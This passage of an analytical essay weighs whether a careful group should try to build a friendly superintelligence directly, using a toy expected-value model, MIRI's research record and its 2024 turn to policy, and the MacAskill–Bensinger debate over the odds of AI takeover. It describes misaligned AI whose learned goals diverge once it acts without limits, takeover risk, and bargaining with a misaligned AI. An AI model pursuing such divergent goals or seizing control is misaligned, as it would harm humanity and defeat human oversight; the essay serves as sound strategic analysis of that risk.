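Under the model, pessimists have more reason to gamble, which is a problem if their pessimism is mistaken. A team that believes s is 5% will go ahead with the project and expect to do good. If s is really 40%, the team lowers humanity's chances by almost three percentage points.

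### Adding near misses

So far the model treats every bad outcome as equally bad. As before, count a friendly future as 1, extinction as 0 and a near miss as −L. Let n be the part of u in which the project produces a near miss. The value of going ahead is then

f + (1 − f − u)s − nL

In the case where the project helped, s was 5%. If one in ten of the project's disasters is a near miss, n is 1%. If a near miss is twice as bad as a friendly future is good (L = 2), the value falls from 0.064 to 0.044. That is below the 0.050 that steering alone offers, so the project now does harm.

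This comparison is unfair to the project because it assumes that nobody else ever produces a near miss. If one in ten of all failures, the project's or anyone else's, is a near miss, the value is 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 2, or −0.14, without the project and about −0.12 with it, so the project helps again. Near misses therefore count against a direct project only if it is more likely than other developers to produce them.

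Yudkowsky has come to think that current methods are unlikely to produce an AI that gets nearly all of human values right. He explained in 2025 that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts little weight on the old worry about such an AI because present technology is too poor to get that close. He expects an AI to learn something that looks roughly right in training but turns out very different once the AI can pursue it without limits. If he is right, L hardly matters for today's AI companies, though it could still matter for a careful group that understood much more than they do.

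### What the model leaves out

The project might change s even if it finishes nothing. If it starts a race or takes researchers away from better plans, steering becomes less likely to work. In the case where s is 5%, a fall to 3.4% would cancel the project's whole benefit. But the research might also help other developers or persuade governments that the problem is serious. In the 20% case, a rise to 20.5% would make up for the danger the project adds. Nobody can estimate these effects to within half a percentage point, so the model can't settle a close case.

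A project can also lower its risk by stopping. If a team drops nine out of ten of its unfriendly designs, u falls from 10% to 1%, and the project is worthwhile for any s below 67%. Stopping doesn't help if the danger comes from results that other people have already read.

The model also counts a catastrophe next year the same as one in fifty years, although billions of people would prefer to have the fifty years. This favors the project, because an accident during a direct attempt would probably come earlier than the failure of a slower plan.

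Finally, people can divide their resources among several plans. An alignment researcher who had signed the Statement on Superintelligence told Dai in reply that governance and technical research both need investment, because each has diminishing returns. This is a good argument for funding some alignment research alongside a campaign for a halt, but a weaker one for a project that intends to launch an AI, since even a single launch can do irreversible harm.

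### MIRI's research since 2013

MIRI's record is the best evidence about f, because MIRI spent years trying to make the direct strategy possible. In early 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser compromised on a new statement of purpose, which said that MIRI would do research, raise awareness and advise others, and would build a superintelligence itself only "as necessary". MIRI then concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. This included work on Löb's theorem and logical uncertainty. MIRI also tried to help the new field of alignment research outside MIRI start well.

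In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a program with much more engineering. According to its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the researchers were looking for new foundations for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all modern AI by repeatedly making small changes to a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. They hoped to build systems whose thinking people could follow from the start, without having to decode a finished network.

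At the end of 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the program had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the program, and others looked for new ideas. Soares still had some hope for the underlying theory, and MIRI continued its separate work on agent foundations. But MIRI was no more optimistic about other alignment researchers' work.

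MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, ready to put all its effort into any idea with a significant chance of working. In 2023 it turned to policy and public communication instead. Its January 2024 announcement gave two main reasons. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. It also had more hope of persuading governments, after Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a shutdown was the magazine's most visited page for a week, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and a US Senate forum opened with a question about the probability of doomsday.

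MIRI still wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed. In terms of the model, its estimate of f had fallen and its estimate of s had risen slightly, but both were still low. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) mentions that it still supports a small amount of alignment research.

### The dissent

The January 2024 announcement includes a note of disagreement from Lisa Thiergart, who, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), managed the research program. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to policy in the short term, but thought that research was its greater strength in the longer term and that it should hire more people to do experiments. She wanted technical work that would support regulation, such as finding measurements to base safety standards on.

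Thiergart also disagreed about the audience. She thought government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies needed stronger technical arguments, preferably based on experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones. She expected more from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from major regulation in the next one to three years. Almost three years later, no government has agreed to the halt MIRI wants, so her caution about regulation looks justified, though this doesn't show that her alternative would have achieved more.

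Her dissent is about what MIRI does best, and she didn't claim in it that alignment is easy. A commenter on the announcement came closer to saying so, and thought researchers might solve technical alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and might not need enhanced intelligence to do it.

### Was the problem too hard, the approach wrong, or the time too short?

Soares was unsure whether the program failed because MIRI had carried it out badly, because the subject was inherently difficult, or because the theory behind it was flawed. He also thought the work was going too slowly for a field with a deadline.

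What people should do next depends on why MIRI failed. If alignment is too hard for present researchers, the failure supports Dai's plan to make people more intelligent first. If MIRI took the wrong approach, other researchers should try different ones. If the problem is solvable but takes thirty years, a long enough delay would be sufficient.

There is some evidence for each explanation. MIRI had able people working on the problem for years, and nobody else has produced a solution that researchers accept for superintelligence. But the researchers in the program that began in 2017 also set out to replace gradient descent, which meant finding another way to make AI as capable as the systems that much larger companies were training. Their failure is strong evidence that it is hard for a small group to invent a rival to the main method of building AI, but weaker evidence about how hard it is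 to align an AI that somebody else has built.

MIRI may also have prepared for the wrong kind of AI. A commenter on its 2025 fundraising appeal, drawing on Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Asterisk*, said that in about 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, was more likely than deep learning to lead to general AI. The commenter complained that he had never explained why he changed his mind. Yudkowsky can answer that AI trained by gradient descent is even harder to understand and so even more dangerous. But that doesn't make a research program aimed at another kind of AI better evidence about the kind that companies built.

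The optimistic commenter on the 2024 announcement thought that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic ideas. In the commenter's view, a field can look hopeless when everyone in it has the wrong concepts, and progress can then come suddenly from someone whose work seemed strange. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, the substance supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the main ideas of special relativity but couldn't give up the old notions of space and time.

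Failed attempts are weaker evidence that the problem is intractable when they share assumptions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem is tractable, in which case each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success. If it is intractable, every attempt fails. After 15 independent failures, the chance that the problem is tractable falls to about 17%. But if the 15 attempts shared so many assumptions that they count as only two independent ones, it falls only to about 45%.

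But the commenter's examples are all famous successes, and people forget most of the strange ideas that led nowhere. Alchemists tried many approaches over centuries and never turned lead into gold. The history of physics shows that one school of thought can fail to solve a problem that is solvable, but not that a breakthrough will come within ten years.

Researchers also don't know how much time they have. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median estimate for the arrival of general AI was nine years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one estimate of 52 years. Someone can believe this problem is solvable and still think nine years is too short to solve it.

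MIRI's record therefore shows fairly clearly that this group could not solve the problem with these methods in the time it thought it had. That is enough to make f very small for the direct strategy as MIRI planned it. The record is much weaker evidence about whether a different group could succeed, or whether the same people could with another fifty years.

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai anticipated the defence that the old plan was worth a try in case friendliness turned out to be easy. This is quite persuasive as a defence of the research, since MIRI never spent more than $7.7 million in a year from 2019 to 2024. A current employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations work a clear success and the later push "absolutely the right bet", although that push produced essentially nothing. But the defence doesn't justify the intention to launch the resulting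 AI.

### How much risk the optimists see

Estimates of the danger still vary widely. Yudkowsky and Soares's website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes today's AI researchers as working blind, "with almost no chance of success". William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement, criticised the book in 2025. He puts the risk that AI takes over at 1% to 10%, depending on the exact definition, and thinks figures up to about 40% fit his general view of the situation.

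MacAskill thinks the book skips the most important period, when AI is roughly as capable as people but not yet far beyond them. During that period, huge numbers of AIs could help people align each new generation. People would also learn much more about what the first superintelligences will be like. He thinks developers have many tools that evolution lacked when it shaped human motives, and that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Developers might even make deals with a misaligned AI if it is risk-averse and keeps its promises.

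He expects the intelligence explosion to be fast but not overwhelming. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one year. He thinks there is perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of a much larger explosion.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that this hope depends on a long list of assumptions. Alignment has to be easy enough to solve with the help of fairly weak AIs, and there must be no sudden breakthroughs. The careful companies have to get everything important right, and the careless ones have to do the same unless somebody stops them. Bensinger thought it would be hard to be more than 90% confident that all of this would hold, and pointed out that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. He compared a slower takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

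MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He agreed that the situation was crazy and said it would be extremely valuable to have the option to slow AI down later. He objected that the book argued that doom was nearly certain and that a global ban was the only response that mattered. He asked how anyone could be so confident that all present work would be insufficient, even with help from AI and some extra time. Another reader asked in reply how anyone could be confident that it would be enough.

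Neither question settles the matter, because uncertainty about alignment doesn't justify a very high estimate or a very low one. Bensinger is right that even a 10% risk of extinction is appalling. But MacAskill is right that the size of the risk affects which plan is best. Suppose a campaign for a global ban has a 2% chance of success and would remove the whole risk:

| Risk of catastrophe | Reduction from campaigning for a ban | Reduction from technical and policy work |
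|---|---|---|
| 10%, and other work removes a tenth of it | 0.2 points | 1 point |
| 95%, and other work removes a hundredth of it | 1.9 points | about 1 point |

On these invented figures, someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy should work on the smaller improvements, while someone who thinks it is almost hopeless should campaign for the ban, even if they share the same values and opinion of governments.

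Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments with automated researchers support part of MacAskill's argument, but only for failures that people already knew how to test for. The evidence on the speed of progress has moved somewhat towards the pessimists. Bensinger recalls that in 2018 Christiano, a leading advocate of the view that AI will advance gradually, put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 30%. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise it to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, which he then lost.

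### When a direct project makes sense

If alignment is easy, a careful group has a better chance of building a friendly AI, but everyone else does too. Optimism about alignment is therefore not in itself a reason to start a direct project. The following invented figures assume that the project has a 12% chance of building a superintelligence first, whatever the difficulty:

| Difficulty of alignment | The project's AI is friendly if it comes first | Good outcome without the project | Good outcome with the project |
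|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 90% | 88% |
| Middling | 40% | 20% | 22% |
| Very hard | 1% | 5% | 4.5% |

The project helps only in the middle row, where alignment is too hard for most developers but not for the careful group. When alignment is easy, the other developers do better because the project is rushing to finish first. When it is very hard, the project almost always builds an unfriendly AI, so even a small chance of a successful halt is worth more.

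Yudkowsky's original argument fits the middle row, because he thought his group understood something that other developers didn't. His present view fits the bottom row, which explains why he could give up the direct strategy without becoming less worried about AI. MacAskill's estimates are closer to the top row if AI takeover is the only danger counted. But he expects people to waste much of the future's potential even if alignment goes well, so his estimate of a good outcome would be lower than 90%.

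Nobody knows which row describes the real world, and what people say about it may influence the result. In the discussion of the 2024 announcement, someone answering for MIRI said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't believe researchers would fail to solve alignment in time. A reader feared that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. A supporter of pausing AI and enhancing human intelligence partly shared this worry. They thought the future could also go well if every safety problem happened to be fairly easy, and they didn't want to persuade people to abandon problems they could have solved with a little more effort.
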